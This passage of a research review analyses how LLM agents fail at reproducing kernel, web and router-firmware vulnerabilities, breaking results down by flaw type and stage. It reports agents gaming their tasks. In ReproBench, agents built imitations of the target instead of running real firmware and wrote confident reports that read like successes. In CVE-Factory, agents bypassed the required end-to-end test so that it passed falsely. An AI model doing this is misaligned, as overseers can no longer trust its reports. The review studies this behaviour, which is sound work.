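| Race condition | 7 of 24 (29.2%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |
| No race condition | 49 of 76 (64.5%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |

Race conditions make up 24% of the flaws but 39% of XHigh's failures (17 of 44). If XHigh had done as well on them as on the other flaws, it would have had eight or nine fewer failures, a reduction of about a fifth.

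Results on a second set of flaws also suggest that race conditions make reproduction harder. Pu and colleagues ran XHigh on 85 kernel flaws that an automated fuzzer had found, and it reproduced 57 of them (67.1%). They attribute the higher rate largely to fuzzers rarely finding complicated race conditions, and the figure is close to the 64.5% for KernelCTF flaws without a race. The rate excludes 15 of the original 100 flaws because their kernels would not build or start.

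SyzDirect, a fuzzer that steers its inputs toward the code that a fix changed, reproduced 42 of the original 100 bugs, according to its developers' paper. Its successes took 11.7 hours on average, whereas XHigh's took 17 minutes.

When an agent fails to reproduce a race, it isn't obvious which group of causes is responsible. An agent that never notices the race has misunderstood the flaw, but one that describes it correctly and can't get the timing right has a more practical problem, which a better tool might solve. In *SyzHarness*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) try such a tool. They argue that language models alone struggle with unpredictable timing and with finding the exact values that trigger a flaw. In their system, the model writes the setup steps and leaves only the uncertain values open, and a conventional fuzzer then searches for values that work.

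### Errors in an object's lifetime

Use-after-free and double-free errors were also harder for the agent to reproduce than out-of-bounds accesses. A direct comparison would be misleading because 22 of the 82 use-after-free and double-free flaws involve a race, but only 1 of the 16 out-of-bounds flaws does. Pu and colleagues therefore compared the two types of error separately among flaws with a race and flaws without one, then combined the results into an odds ratio.

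The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures. Among the flaws without a race, XHigh reproduced 13 out-of-bounds flaws and failed on 2, so the odds were 13/2, or 6.5. It reproduced 36 use-after-free and double-free flaws and failed on 24, so the odds were 36/24, or 1.5. The odds ratio is one divided by the other:

odds ratio = 1.5 / 6.5 ≈ 0.23

A ratio below 1 means that the agent is less likely to reproduce the use-after-free and double-free flaws than the other kind. After adding the flaws with a race, Pu and colleagues get ratios of 0.20 for XHigh (p = 0.023) and 0.13 for Medium (p = 0.002).

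Among flaws without a race, XHigh succeeded on 60% of the use-after-free and double-free flaws and 87% of the out-of-bounds flaws. That gap is large but much smaller than fivefold, because an odds ratio of 0.20 compares odds rather than success rates.

The estimate also depends on very few cases, since XHigh failed on only two out-of-bounds flaws. If it had failed on two more, the adjusted odds ratio would have been about 0.46. The direction of the difference is fairly secure because both settings show it, but its exact size is uncertain.

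On CyberGym, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4 did nearly as well on use-after-free reads as on out-of-bounds reads, perhaps because producing a valid file was hard enough to hide other differences. A kernel PoC is a program that makes requests directly to the kernel. The agent must still combine those requests correctly, but it usually doesn't need to reconstruct a whole file format first.

The agent had the same tools for both kinds of flaws, so its trouble with object-lifetime errors fits the idea that security reasoning is the main obstacle. But reproducing these errors may also take longer sequences of requests, and each extra request is another chance for an ordinary programming mistake.

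XHigh's success rate did not clearly depend on which part of the kernel contained the flaw. It reproduced 56.0% of flaws in general networking code, 52.9% in the network filter and 57.1% in BPF, a component that runs small programs inside the kernel. If the model knew less about one of these areas, its success rate there would probably have been lower, although the BPF figure is based on only seven flaws.

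### Reaching the code without triggering the flaw

Most of the failed runs with breakpoints reached code the agent was interested in. Of XHigh's 44 failed runs, 29 set breakpoints, and in all 29 the kernel stopped at at least one. The same happened in 18 of the 22 failed Medium runs that set breakpoints. Pu and colleagues conclude that reaching the relevant code is usually not the bottleneck.

That conclusion is reasonable for these runs, but the remaining 15 failed XHigh runs set no breakpoints, so there is no such evidence about them. The agent also chose the breakpoints itself. If it misunderstood the flaw, it may have put them in the wrong place and still seen the kernel stop there.

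Hitting a breakpoint, even one in the right place, shows only that the code ran. In the invented LAMP viewer, a breakpoint on the drawing code would stop the program for any file that contains a picture, but the use-after-free happens only if the file has deleted the layer first. A kernel agent can likewise reach the faulty line many times without creating the conditions that trigger the bug.

### Thirteen flaws the agent never reproduced

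Pu and colleagues examined 13 flaws that the agent had not reproduced in any setting, including the ablations, to find out why it failed. These were the only such flaws for which a KernelCTF participant had published a technical write-up.

| Main cause | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete root-cause analysis | 8 | 62% |
| Environment, such as a difference in kernel configuration | 3 | 23% |
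| The agent could not hit the short time window of a race | 2 | 15% |

Root-cause analysis here means working out what is wrong in the code and how the error arises, so the eight cases in the first row are security-reasoning failures. Neither tool use nor a lack of resources is the main cause in any of the 13 cases.

The three environment cases are a little surprising, since the agent didn't have to build anything. A kernel has thousands of optional features, and a flaw may depend on one that the build leaves out or sets differently. The script had set these options before the agent started, so one could also call these cases benchmark faults. Excluding them, root-cause analysis accounts for eight of the remaining ten cases.

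The write-ups make the labels more trustworthy than those in many other reviews, because the reader of a failed run can compare the agent's theory with an explanation from someone who exploited the flaw, without having to judge the theory by how plausible it sounds.

Thirteen cases is a very small sample, however. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends methods such as the Wilson interval for small samples, because the usual formula for a margin of error becomes unreliable. The 95% Wilson interval is 36% to 82% for the 8 root-cause errors and 8% to 50% for the 3 environment cases. Root-cause errors could therefore be anywhere from a large minority to the great majority of such failures.

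These intervals are also valid only if the 13 flaws are a random sample, which they aren't. At most 35 flaws can have failed in every setting, and the review covers only those with a write-up. The direction of the resulting bias is hard to guess. Participants may have been more inclined to write about unusual or intricate flaws, and intricate flaws are easier to misunderstand, but the model may have already read about a flaw that has a public explanation.

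The review probably overstates the share of root-cause errors among all failed runs because it covers only flaws that the agent never reproduced. An agent that mistypes a command or misses the timing of a race may well succeed on another attempt, which removes the flaw from the review. A misleading patch misleads the agent every time, although a missing kernel option is just as persistent.

### Two misunderstandings in detail

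Pu and colleagues describe one of the eight root-cause failures in detail. The fix changed how the kernel handles one type of object, and the commit message mentioned the same type. The agent concluded that the kernel releases an object of this type too early and then keeps using it. It tried to trigger that error in every setting and failed, because the flaw damages a different, related type that neither the commit message nor the changed code names.

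Commit messages can mislead as well as help. XHigh reproduced six flaws only when it didn't have the message, though some of these successes were probably luck.

The agent made things worse by sticking with its first theory when the expected error didn't appear. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents should consider several theories and abandon one sooner when its predictions fail. A debugger would help little here, because it shows only what the agent chooses to inspect.

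Their second example isn't among the 13, because the agent reproduced the flaw once. The flaw appears only if the kernel uses a particular implementation of its encryption functions that queues requests. In most runs, the agent read the files that declare these functions but not the code that implements them, so it missed that the choice of implementation mattered. In one XHigh run, it read further, found the condition and made the kernel use the right implementation.

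That run used the simpler prompt, which didn't advise the agent to study the code carefully. The success may have been luck, but it shows that the model could do the necessary reasoning once it had read the right files. Pu and colleagues count the other runs as failures of root-cause analysis. One could also call them tool-use failures, since the agent had a code-search tool and didn't use it thoroughly.

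### Newer models and unscreened flaws

Newer models trigger kernel flaws more often. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned 20 Linux kernel flaws into 25 tasks and gave agents the description and patch for each flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code caused a confirmed kernel error in 21 tasks (84%), within a limit of 200 tool calls. GPT-5.4 did so in 17 and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 3.

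The 84% isn't directly comparable with K-REPRO's 56%, because the flaws are different and some count more than once. The tasks also require the agent to go beyond a crash and gain a specific kind of control over the kernel, such as the ability to read a protected value. Opus 4.6 did this in 14 tasks and failed in 11. In 7 of those failures it had reached the flaw, so for this model the main difficulty came after reproduction.

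The causes of failure look very different when nobody has screened the flaws by exploiting them first. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) tested whether an ordinary Android app could trigger flaws that developers had fixed in the main Linux kernel. Their agent, which used the newer OpenAI model GPT-5.6 Sol, reproduced 38 of 152 flaws. In over 60% of the 114 failures, Android's permission rules blocked the app. In roughly another 20%, the Android kernel had the necessary feature turned off.

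Many of these 114 cases are failures only in the sense that the agent produced no PoC. If an app can't reach the flaw, giving up is correct. The costs fit this reading. A failed attempt typically cost $2.70 and a successful one $8.41, because the agent stopped early once it met an obstacle. With K-REPRO, failed runs cost more than twice as much as successful ones on average, as one would expect when a PoC exists and the agent keeps looking for it.

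Some faulty reasoning also affected the Android figures, but it happened before the agent started. A language model had checked all 152 flaws and judged that an ordinary app could reach them and that the kernel had the necessary features turned on. In about 80% of the failures, one of those judgments was wrong, unless the agent was mistaken about what blocked it.

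## Testing each stage of web vulnerability reproduction separately

In the kernel study, a fixed script built the target. A web application needs more preparation, and an agent that has to do this work can fail before it looks for the flaw. Liu and colleagues therefore tested agents separately on setting up the target, locating the flaw and writing the PoC for their 80 web vulnerabilities, then had the same agents attempt the whole task.

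The October 2025 study covers two coding scaffolds, OpenHands and SWE-agent, and CAI, a scaffold built for penetration testing. Each ran with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. Newer models have since replaced these models.

Liu and colleagues started with 744 candidate flaws and dropped every project larger than 30 megabytes, which left 224 before the final selection. The agents were therefore never tested on the biggest applications, which are probably among the hardest to set up.

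### Supplying the answers to earlier stages

In each single-stage test, the researchers supply correct answers from the earlier stages, so a failure at one stage can't cause a failure at the next. The PoC test, for example, starts with a running application and the exact file and line of the flaw, whereas the end-to-end task supplies only the source code and the description. *PentestEval* (2025), a benchmark for penetration testing, also gives agents experts' answers from the previous stage.

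The alternative is to test each stage only on the flaws that got through the previous one. *CVE-Genie* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) did this while choosing models for its reproduction system. The agents set up 32 of 60 applications, wrote working exploits for 16 of those 32, and wrote valid checks for 15 of the 16 exploits. The exploit stage's success rate is therefore 50%, but this leaves out the 28 flaws whose software the agents couldn't set up, which may also be harder to exploit.

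Besides the one-hour limit, Liu and colleagues let agents spend up to $2 on a single stage and $5 on the whole task. With Claude Sonnet 4, successful end-to-end runs took 26 to 34 minutes on average and cost about $2. These averages cover only successes, so they don't show how many failures the limits caused.

### Success rates by stage

The table shows success rates on the 80 flaws, starting with the best end-to-end results over three tries. In the location column, an agent succeeds if the right line is among its first three guesses.

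| Scaffold and model | Setup | Location (line) | PoC runs | PoC triggers the flaw | End to end, one try | End to end, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.8% | 23.8% | 70.0% | 21.3% | 10.0% | 22.5% |
| OpenHands, GPT-4.1 | 32.5% | 31.3% | 56.3% | 16.3% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 66.3% | 13.8% | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| CAI, GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 35.0% | 25.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 16.3% |
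| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 22.5% | 27.5% | 58.8% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 17.5% | 52.5% | 10.0% | 6.3% | 13.8% |
| CAI, Claude Sonnet 4 | 35.0% | 32.5% | 56.3% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 12.5% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.0% | 21.3% | 56.3% | 8.8% | 5.0% | 11.3% |
| CAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.8% | 26.3% | 33.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% | 10.0% |

Agents did badly at every stage. They set up between 20.0% and 38.8% of the applications and found the right line for 17.5% to 35.0% of the flaws. All nine combinations did worst at triggering the flaws, succeeding only 8.8% to 21.3% of the time even with a running application and the flaw's exact location.

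Liu and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is getting from a PoC that runs to one that triggers the flaw. The strength of this conclusion depends on the denominator of the trigger rate. The paper defines the rate as a share of the PoCs that ran, but every published rate equals a whole number of flaws out of 80. That would be an odd coincidence under the paper's definition, so the rates are more likely shares of all 80 flaws.

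On that reading, the conclusion holds for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, where only 17 of 56 running PoCs triggered the flaw, but not for CAI with GPT-4.1, where 16 of 20 did. For the other 60 flaws, CAI never produced a PoC that ran without errors, which is closer to an ordinary programming failure. If the paper's definition is right, only 4 of CAI's 20 running PoCs worked, and the conclusion holds for both agents.

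### Why the exact line isn't enough

A web PoC has to reach the faulty line of code through a page the attacker can open. In *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how often PoCs failed because they lacked this path. They spent more than 600 hours building environments for 100 web flaws by hand, so setup couldn't fail. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 then wrote PoCs from text alone, without tools.

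Given the description, the patch and the files it changed, GPT-4o succeeded on 21% of the flaws and DeepSeek-R1 on 34%. In 81.0% of GPT-4o's failures, the text it was given lacked code that connects a public page to the faulty file. In 60.8%, including some of the same failures, the text lacked details of the flaw itself, such as how the application filters the attacker's input.

When the researchers added the missing functions, success rose to 38% for GPT-4o and 54% for DeepSeek-R1. Missing context was therefore an obstacle, but GPT-4o still failed on most of the flaws when given the relevant code.

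An agent with the whole repository can look up the missing code itself. If it doesn't, the failure should be classified as a security reasoning error or careless use of the search tool rather than a lack of information.

### Flaws that fail at several stages

If setup and triggering were independent, multiplying their success rates would predict how often an agent manages both. For OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, 28.8% times 21.3% is about 6%, but the agent succeeded end to end on 10.0% of the flaws at the first try. Eight of the nine combinations did better than their predicted rates, even though the predictions leave out the need to locate the flaw.

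The likely reason is that the applications an agent can set up also tend to have flaws it can trigger. The rates give a rough estimate of how much the failures overlap, if we assume that OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 succeeds end to end exactly when it would succeed at both setup and PoC writing. The 80 flaws then divide as follows.

| | Agent can trigger the flaw | Agent can't trigger the flaw |
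|---|---|---|
| Agent can set up the application | 8 | 15 |
| Agent can't set up the application | 9 | 48 |

The earliest-blocker rule would attribute 57 of the 72 failures (79%) to setup. But perfect setup alone would fix only 9 of the 72, and perfect triggering alone would fix 15. The other 48, two-thirds of the total, would need both. The invented three-stage example has the same pattern, but here the two problems occur together more often than they would if the stages failed independently.

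In the table, the agent triggers 35% of the flaws whose applications it can set up (8 of 23), compared with 21% of all 80. A study that tested PoC writing only after successful setup would therefore overstate how well the agent writes PoCs.

These counts are approximate because they combine separate runs and ignore location. They also depend on chance. With three tries at the whole task, the agent reproduced 18 flaws, one more than it triggered in the PoC test with everything supplied. It must therefore sometimes be able to trigger at least one flaw in the table's "can't trigger" column.

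CAI with Gemini 2.5 Pro is the exception. Based on its success rates for the separate stages, its expected overall rate was 6.8%, but its actual rate was only 3.8%. CAI did best at setup and location, but Liu and colleagues found that it often didn't produce the required files. An agent that does well when given the researchers' answers may still be bad at carrying its own results from one stage to the next.

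### Differences between types of flaw

The type of flaw explains most of the overlap between stages. The next table gives the results for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4.

| Type of flaw | What the attacker does | Flaws | Setup | PoC triggers the flaw | End to end, three tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype pollution | Changes properties that all objects in a JavaScript program share | 8 | 75% | 50% | 63% |
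| Cross-site request forgery | Makes a logged-in user's browser send an unwanted request | 5 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Path traversal | Reaches files outside the permitted folder | 11 | 45% | 27% | 36% |
| Cross-site scripting | Runs a script in another user's browser | 19 | 21% | 11% | 16% |
| Server-side request forgery | Makes the server send requests for the attacker | 13 | 15% | 8% | 15% |
| Remote code execution | Runs code on the server | 12 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
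| SQL injection | Slips commands into a database query | 12 | 8% | 0% | 0% |

The types that are easy to set up are also easy to trigger. Multiplying the two rates within each type and adding the results predicts about 7.4 end-to-end successes, close to the 8 the agent achieved on its first try. Using the overall rates from the same breakdown predicts only 4. (The breakdown gives an overall trigger rate of 18%, not the 21.3% in the main results.) With so few successes, the match may be partly luck, but differences between types seem to account for most of the overlap.

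Prototype pollution usually affects a library, so the agent only has to install the library and its dependencies. The other types affect running services. Liu and colleagues blame the low rates for cross-site scripting and server-side request forgery on applications that need databases, separate front and back ends, and other components.

SQL injection had the worst results at every stage. The agent set up one of the 12 applications and triggered none of the flaws. It also never named the right file in the location test, where the researchers had already set up the application. A missing database can't explain that failure, so at least some of the agent's trouble was with reading the code.

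Databases seem to be less of an obstacle for newer agents. In *CVE-Factory* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude agents turn CVE entries into working environments with tests. The agents succeeded 6% more often on tasks with two containers than on tasks with one, and 83% of the two-container tasks pair an application with a database. They apparently do well on these tasks because the arrangement is standard. With three or four containers, success fell to 10% below the single-container level.

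SQL injection still caused problems for these agents, but for a different reason. Manual checks found a false-success rate of 37.9%. Luo and colleagues had asked for a test that goes through the whole application, from the web page to the database, but after repeated failures agents often called the application's internal functions directly. This may exercise the faulty code without showing that an attacker could reach it.

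### Two readings of a failed login

Liu and colleagues also used 12 SQL injection flaws to test how login affects the agents' results. They gave the agents a working login token, told them to log in themselves, or gave no help with login. The table shows how often the PoC triggered the flaw in each case.

| | Token supplied | Told to log in | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Claude Sonnet 4 (best) | 67% | 50% | 8% |
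| Average of nine combinations | 50% | 28% | 3% |
| CAI, GPT-4.1 (worst) | 33% | 8% | 0% |

In the main PoC test, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 triggered none of the SQL injection flaws. With a login token, it triggered 8 of 12, so it could evidently write a working injection for most of them. From the main result alone, a reader might have concluded that the model didn't understand SQL injection.

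There is a good case for treating these as environment failures, because an account and a valid session are part of a working test setup, and a human tester would normally receive them from whoever runs the application. The researchers also banned browsers, so the agents had to log in through command-line requests. This can be tricky even for someone who understands the flaw, because a login form may require hidden values that a browser sends automatically.

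Failing to log in is arguably a reasoning failure, because the login is one of the conditions for triggering the flaw. For OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, the instruction to log in raised the number of successes from 1 to 6, while the token added only 2 more. If the instruction contained no new password or account, the agent had been able to log in all along but hadn't realized that it needed to. Otherwise, part of the gain came from supplying information the agent lacked.

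The weaker combinations had more trouble with the login itself. For CAI with GPT-4.1, the instruction added one success and the token added three. Across all nine combinations, the instruction turned 27 of 108 attempts into successes, and the token did the same for another 24. A single label for login failures would therefore combine two problems of about equal size, not knowing that a login is necessary and failing to log in.

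Half of the attempts failed even with a token, so login wasn't the only obstacle. The experiment also covered only 12 flaws, so the 95% Wilson interval for the 67% runs from 39% to 86%, and the gap between 67% and 50% is only two flaws. The direction of the effect is more reliable, since all nine combinations did worse when they had to log in themselves and worse again without the instruction.

### Extra reasoning on ten flaws

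Liu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 with and without enhanced reasoning on ten of the flaws. Enhanced reasoning didn't improve the trigger rate in any of the three scaffolds, which suggests that triggering didn't fail mainly because the model reasoned too little. With OpenHands, it did raise the success rate from 60% to 70% for setup and from 40% to 70% for finding the right file.

Liu and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning helps with analysis, such as locating code, but does little for practical tasks, such as triggering the vulnerability. The login results fit that explanation, since an agent can't obtain a missing token by reasoning longer.

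But ten flaws are too few to settle the question. With extra reasoning, setup succeeded for one more flaw and location for three more. The ten also seem easier than average, because OpenHands set up 60% of their applications without extra reasoning but only 28.8% of the full set. OpenHands already has a tool that prompts the model to think between actions, so its baseline included some structured reasoning. On CyberGym, which required no login, GPT-5 nearly tripled its score when it reasoned more.

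### Separate stages with 2026 models

Newer models are much better at triggering web flaws when the target application is already set up. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro in two penetration-testing scaffolds, Hexstrike-AI and CyberStrikeAI, on 70 web applications that the researchers had set up. The agent first had to give the flaw's CVE number. If it failed, the researchers gave it the correct number before it attempted the attack.

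The agents identified 46% to 61% of the flaws and successfully attacked 44% to 61% of the targets. In the best case, Hexstrike-AI with Gemini 3 Pro identified 38 flaws and exploited 43, so it must have exploited at least five that it hadn't identified. An ordinary end-to-end test would probably have counted those as failures.

Yu and colleagues consider such masking a major weakness of end-to-end tests. Their data support this less clearly for CyberStrikeAI, which, with both models, exploited fewer flaws than it identified. Some masking may still have occurred, but the totals can't show it.

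These rates are far above the 8.8% to 21.3% that Liu and colleagues measured for triggering, but the targets also differ. Yu and colleagues took their targets from Vulhub and Vulfocus, two public collections of vulnerable applications, so the models may have seen attacks on them in training. *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a February 2026 score of 90.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex on CVE-Bench, where GPT-4o agents failed on most of the flaws in 2025.

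Yu and colleagues also gave the agents a knowledge base with PoC templates. Success rose by 20 to 23 percentage points in every combination, to between 64% and 81%. Lack of knowledge about the particular flaw was therefore a common obstacle. But a template contains much of the solution, so the gain doesn't show that an explanation of the flaw alone would have helped as much.

Yu and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Pro with templates on 50 of the targets in five scaffolds, and the number of successful attacks ranged from 31 to 45 depending on the scaffold. The model and templates were the same each time, so the gap of 14 targets must come from the scaffolds or from chance. Many of the failures in the weaker scaffolds were therefore avoidable without a better model.

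*One Pipeline Does Not Fit All* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) describes TAILOR, the closest later counterpart to the end-to-end task. TAILOR runs mostly on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and can use a browser. It treats login as a separate stage. After building the application, it creates the accounts, sessions and tokens that the PoC will need, and only then attempts the attack.

TAILOR reproduced 93 of 157 web flaws (59.2%), with a limit of three tries and $10 per flaw. For cross-site scripting it reproduced 24 of 31 (77%), compared with 16% for OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4. TAILOR used a newer model, but it was also tested on different flaws, had a larger budget, and could use patches and published PoCs. The browser probably helped too, because cross-site scripting attacks run inside one.

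To test how much the login stage helps, the researchers removed it, along with related planning and checks, and reran the system on ten flaws that the full version had reproduced. Five still passed verification. This test probably overstates the stage's value, because the full system had already succeeded on all ten, so the results could only stay the same or get worse, and some would have failed on a second run anyway. One of the five failures happened while the system was building the application, before it needed any login.

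Even so, the newer model reproduced half of the flaws without the extra help, whereas the 2025 agents almost never succeeded without help with login. The comparison is loose because the later set covers mostly access-control flaws and no SQL injection, but it suggests that a newer model can work out more of the necessary accounts and sessions by itself.

Most of TAILOR's failed attempts still ended during setup. Of its 88 failures, including 24 on software other than web applications, 52 (59%) stopped while it was building the environment, 16 during exploitation and 20 at verification. Each failure is counted under the first stage that blocked it, and TAILOR was not tested separately on a prepared target, so it is unknown how many of the 52 flaws it could have triggered in a working application.

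## Tasks where the agent must build or find the target itself

Agents in the web studies often had to build their targets, but they could start from the source code. In ReproBench, which He and colleagues compiled from 30 flaws in connected devices, an agent starts with only a CVE number.

Unlike an open-source project, a device firmware image contains compiled programs and is sometimes encrypted. Even in an emulator, the programs often crash at startup because they expect hardware and stored settings that a test machine lacks. Agents therefore have the least help on ReproBench, and its results are a poor guide to how often they fail to build ordinary software. Studies of agents that build open-source projects from a CVE record, such as CVE-GENIE, are a better guide.

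### Six phases and the real-program rule

He and colleagues divide the work into six phases and score each one separately. They don't tell the agent about the phases.

| Phase | Points | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | 15 | Find the device, the affected version and the faulty component |
| Firmware acquisition | 15 | Download the right image and confirm its version |
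| Extraction | 15 | Unpack the image into usable files |
| Program identification | 15 | Find the program that contains the flaw |
| Rehosting | 20 | Start that program away from its device, usually in an emulator |
| Triggering | 20 | Run a PoC against it and record the effect |

These points make up 80% of the overall score, and the agent's written plan makes up the rest.

In the last two phases, only the device's real program counts. This rule also excludes copying the faulty function into a test program and analyzing the code without running it. An agent that turns to an imitation keeps any points it earned earlier, including those for a genuine attempt to start the firmware.

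Because of the partial credit, a model can score high without reproducing anything. MiMo-V2.5 had the second-highest average of the five models, 52.9 out of 100 counting its best attempt at each flaw, but it never triggered a flaw in real firmware.

### How the 450 runs ended

Each model attempted each flaw three times, for a total of 450 runs. The table also includes the runs that fall outside He and colleagues' five failure groups.

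| Outcome | Runs | Share of all runs | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent substituted a simulation | 204 | 45.3% | 47.0% |
| The agent couldn't get the firmware running | 93 | 20.7% | 21.4% |
| The agent didn't obtain the firmware | 75 | 16.7% | 17.3% |
| Extraction failed | 36 | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| Infrastructure failed | 15 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Failure outside these groups | 11 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
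| Success | 16 | 3.6% | |

The scorer may have marked the 11 runs outside the groups as ambiguous. He et al. have a label for such runs, and they report that the scorer sometimes produced mixed or undefined labels.

In the first four groups, the agent didn't get the real software working. If all four count as environment failures, they make up 408 of the 434 failed runs (94%). This is by far the highest share in any of the studies, although some of the 408 would fit better in another group.

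The 16 successes came from five of the 30 flaws. Six were on a Xiaomi router with the same processor type as the test machine, so the router's program could run directly. Another six were on MikroTik's router software, which also comes in a version for virtual machines. GLM-5.2 achieved the other four by running programs from Tenda and D-Link routers in an emulator. He et al. conclude that agents can succeed only on devices with the same processor type as the test machine, but the four emulator successes don't fit that conclusion.

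### Why security reasoning hardly appears

Almost no failures in this breakdown are attributed to security reasoning, mainly because the scorer labeled each run by the earliest problem that blocked it, and most runs stopped long before the agent had to work out how to trigger the flaw. Counting each model's best attempt at each flaw, agents averaged 13.9 of 15 points for gathering information but only 3.7 of 20 for rehosting and 2.8 of 20 for triggering.

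The list of labels also has no group for security reasoning. If an agent starts the real program but its PoC has no effect, the failure goes into the same group as firmware that never starts. Choosing the wrong program counts as an extraction failure, and getting the facts of the flaw wrong is grouped with failing to obtain the firmware. An agent could make any of these mistakes because it misunderstood the flaw.

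The extraction-failure group also includes tool misuse. In one run on a D-Link device, GLM-5.2 downloaded and unpacked the firmware correctly. It then mistyped a name in a script for a decompiler, a tool that reconstructs readable code from a compiled program, so it couldn't confirm where the flaw was. It never tried to start the program.

Few runs could have failed at triggering alone, because the best attempt earned near-full marks for rehosting in only 11 of the 150 combinations of flaw and model. Eight of those 11 also earned near-full marks for triggering.

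That success rate is only weak evidence that triggering is easy once the firmware runs. The sample is tiny, and devices that are easy to rehost may also have flaws that are easy to trigger, as seems to be the case for web applications. The 94% therefore shows only where agents stopped. Researchers would have to supply working firmware to find out how many of those runs would have succeeded with it.

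### Why agents build imitations

According to He and colleagues, the agents often produced valid crash signals, well-formed PoCs and coherent reports for a simulation rather than a program from the device. Someone who read only the final report could easily mistake such a run for a success.

The most obvious explanation is that the real environment is too hard to run. Some agents downloaded the firmware and tried to start it, but hit an emulator error and rewrote the faulty part in C or Python instead. He et al. found that many gave up on rehosting after one or two errors. These runs can fairly be called environment failures, although more persistence might have saved some of them.

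In 14 of 15 runs on CVE-2020-14140, a flaw in Xiaomi routers, the agent assumed that the firmware was unavailable, never tried to download it, and wrote a Python server to attack instead. In the remaining run, the agent checked Xiaomi's download site and found the firmware there. The difficulty of building the environment doesn't explain what happened in the other 14 runs, because the agent never tried to build it.

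However, trying the download wouldn't have been enough to reproduce the flaw. The agent that obtained the firmware analyzed its code but didn't trigger the flaw in a running device program. The agents in the other 14 runs gave up early, and may well have run into more problems if they had continued.

Agents also seem to have given up too early on other flaws. He and colleagues looked for phases in which a minority of runs earned at least half the points while most earned less than a quarter. They found such a split for 19 flaws, and for 12 of them it occurred at firmware acquisition. In those 12 cases, at least one agent had obtained the firmware, so it was possible to get.

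He and colleagues also selected only flaws whose firmware could be obtained, so an agent that assumed the firmware was unavailable was usually wrong. There may be exceptions, since they mention two flaws with dead or region-locked download links.

A misunderstanding of the task is harder to rule out. An agent may think that a small program with the same type of flaw is an acceptable demonstration. That could explain why agents wrote confident reports about their simulations instead of reporting failure. Agents also build imitations outside device firmware, as in *PoC-Gym*, where the imitations replaced ordinary software libraries.

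Evidence from CVE-GENIE suggests that clearer instructions alone may not solve the problem. In that system, one model sets up the software and a second model, the critic, checks the work. When setup failed, the first model often built a simplified substitute. The critic flagged the substitutes, but they persisted even after five rounds of feedback. The setup model was o4-mini, which is much older than the models in ReproBench, so newer agents may respond better to feedback.

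The 204 simulations probably have a mix of these causes, and He and colleagues don't report how many agents tried the real firmware first. They note that stronger models didn't necessarily simulate less, and attribute the behavior to difficult tasks and default habits. If habit explains much of the behavior, a scaffold that requires a download attempt could move many runs into a later failure group without making the agent better at security.

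The boundary between simulation and the other groups is also unclear. In the NETGEAR run described earlier, the agent built an imitation, but the scorer gave it the main label of failure to obtain the firmware. The 14 Xiaomi runs look much the same.

If each run were labeled strictly by its earliest blocker, few would be labeled as simulations, because an agent usually turns to a simulation after something else has stopped it. The 204 runs with that label therefore include an unknown number in which the agent first had trouble obtaining, unpacking or starting firmware. The share of runs with a simulation must be higher than 45.3%, since at least one such run is in another group.

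### Differences between types of flaw

ReproBench covers three types of vulnerability, with ten vulnerabilities and 150 runs for each type. Counting the best of three attempts, the agents averaged 58.5 on buffer overflows, 48.9 on command injections and 46.0 on authentication bypasses.

Agents obtained the firmware in 73% of the buffer-overflow runs, but in half of the command-injection runs they scored nothing after gathering information. He et al. think the difference arises because a command injection is easy to imitate. A short Python script can accept a malicious command and run it. A buffer overflow depends on how the real program arranges its memory, so the agent has a reason to look for that program.

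That would support the idea that agents simulate when a simulation looks good enough. But the devices also differ, and the two flaws with dead or region-locked links are both command injections. With only ten flaws of each type, a few difficult downloads could explain a good part of the gap.

Authentication bypasses were the hardest to locate. Agents averaged 3.1 of 15 points for identifying the faulty program, compared with 7.1 for buffer overflows. A buffer overflow often involves a copying function that an agent can search for by name, but a bypass may come from a missing check, which a text search can't find. This difference in scores is the closest that ReproBench comes to evidence about security reasoning, but it is indirect. Agents obtained the firmware more often for buffer overflows, and an agent without the firmware scores almost nothing at this phase.

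The counts of successful runs don't show a clear ranking of the vulnerability types. Agents succeeded in four buffer-overflow runs, which covered three different flaws. They succeeded in six runs for each of the other types, but within each type, all six reproduced the same flaw.

### One scaffold, one machine and a model as scorer

All the agents used OpenCode, a general-purpose coding scaffold, with the same prompt and tools. This makes the models easier to compare, but another scaffold might have produced fewer simulations. The five models included low-cost ones, so the results may not apply to the strongest models.

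GLM-5.2 worked for 25 minutes on average and had 10 of the 16 successes, while GPT-5.5 worked for four minutes and had three. He and colleagues attribute GLM-5.2's lead to its persistence in finding firmware and its better backup plans. Money was probably not the main constraint, since the average run cost $0.89 of the $5 budget set in the prompt.

GPT-5.5's results are less reliable than the others because technical faults left 35 of its 90 runs with no recorded trace, compared with 3 for MiMo-V2.5. Some of its apparent failures may therefore have been caused by these faults rather than by the model.

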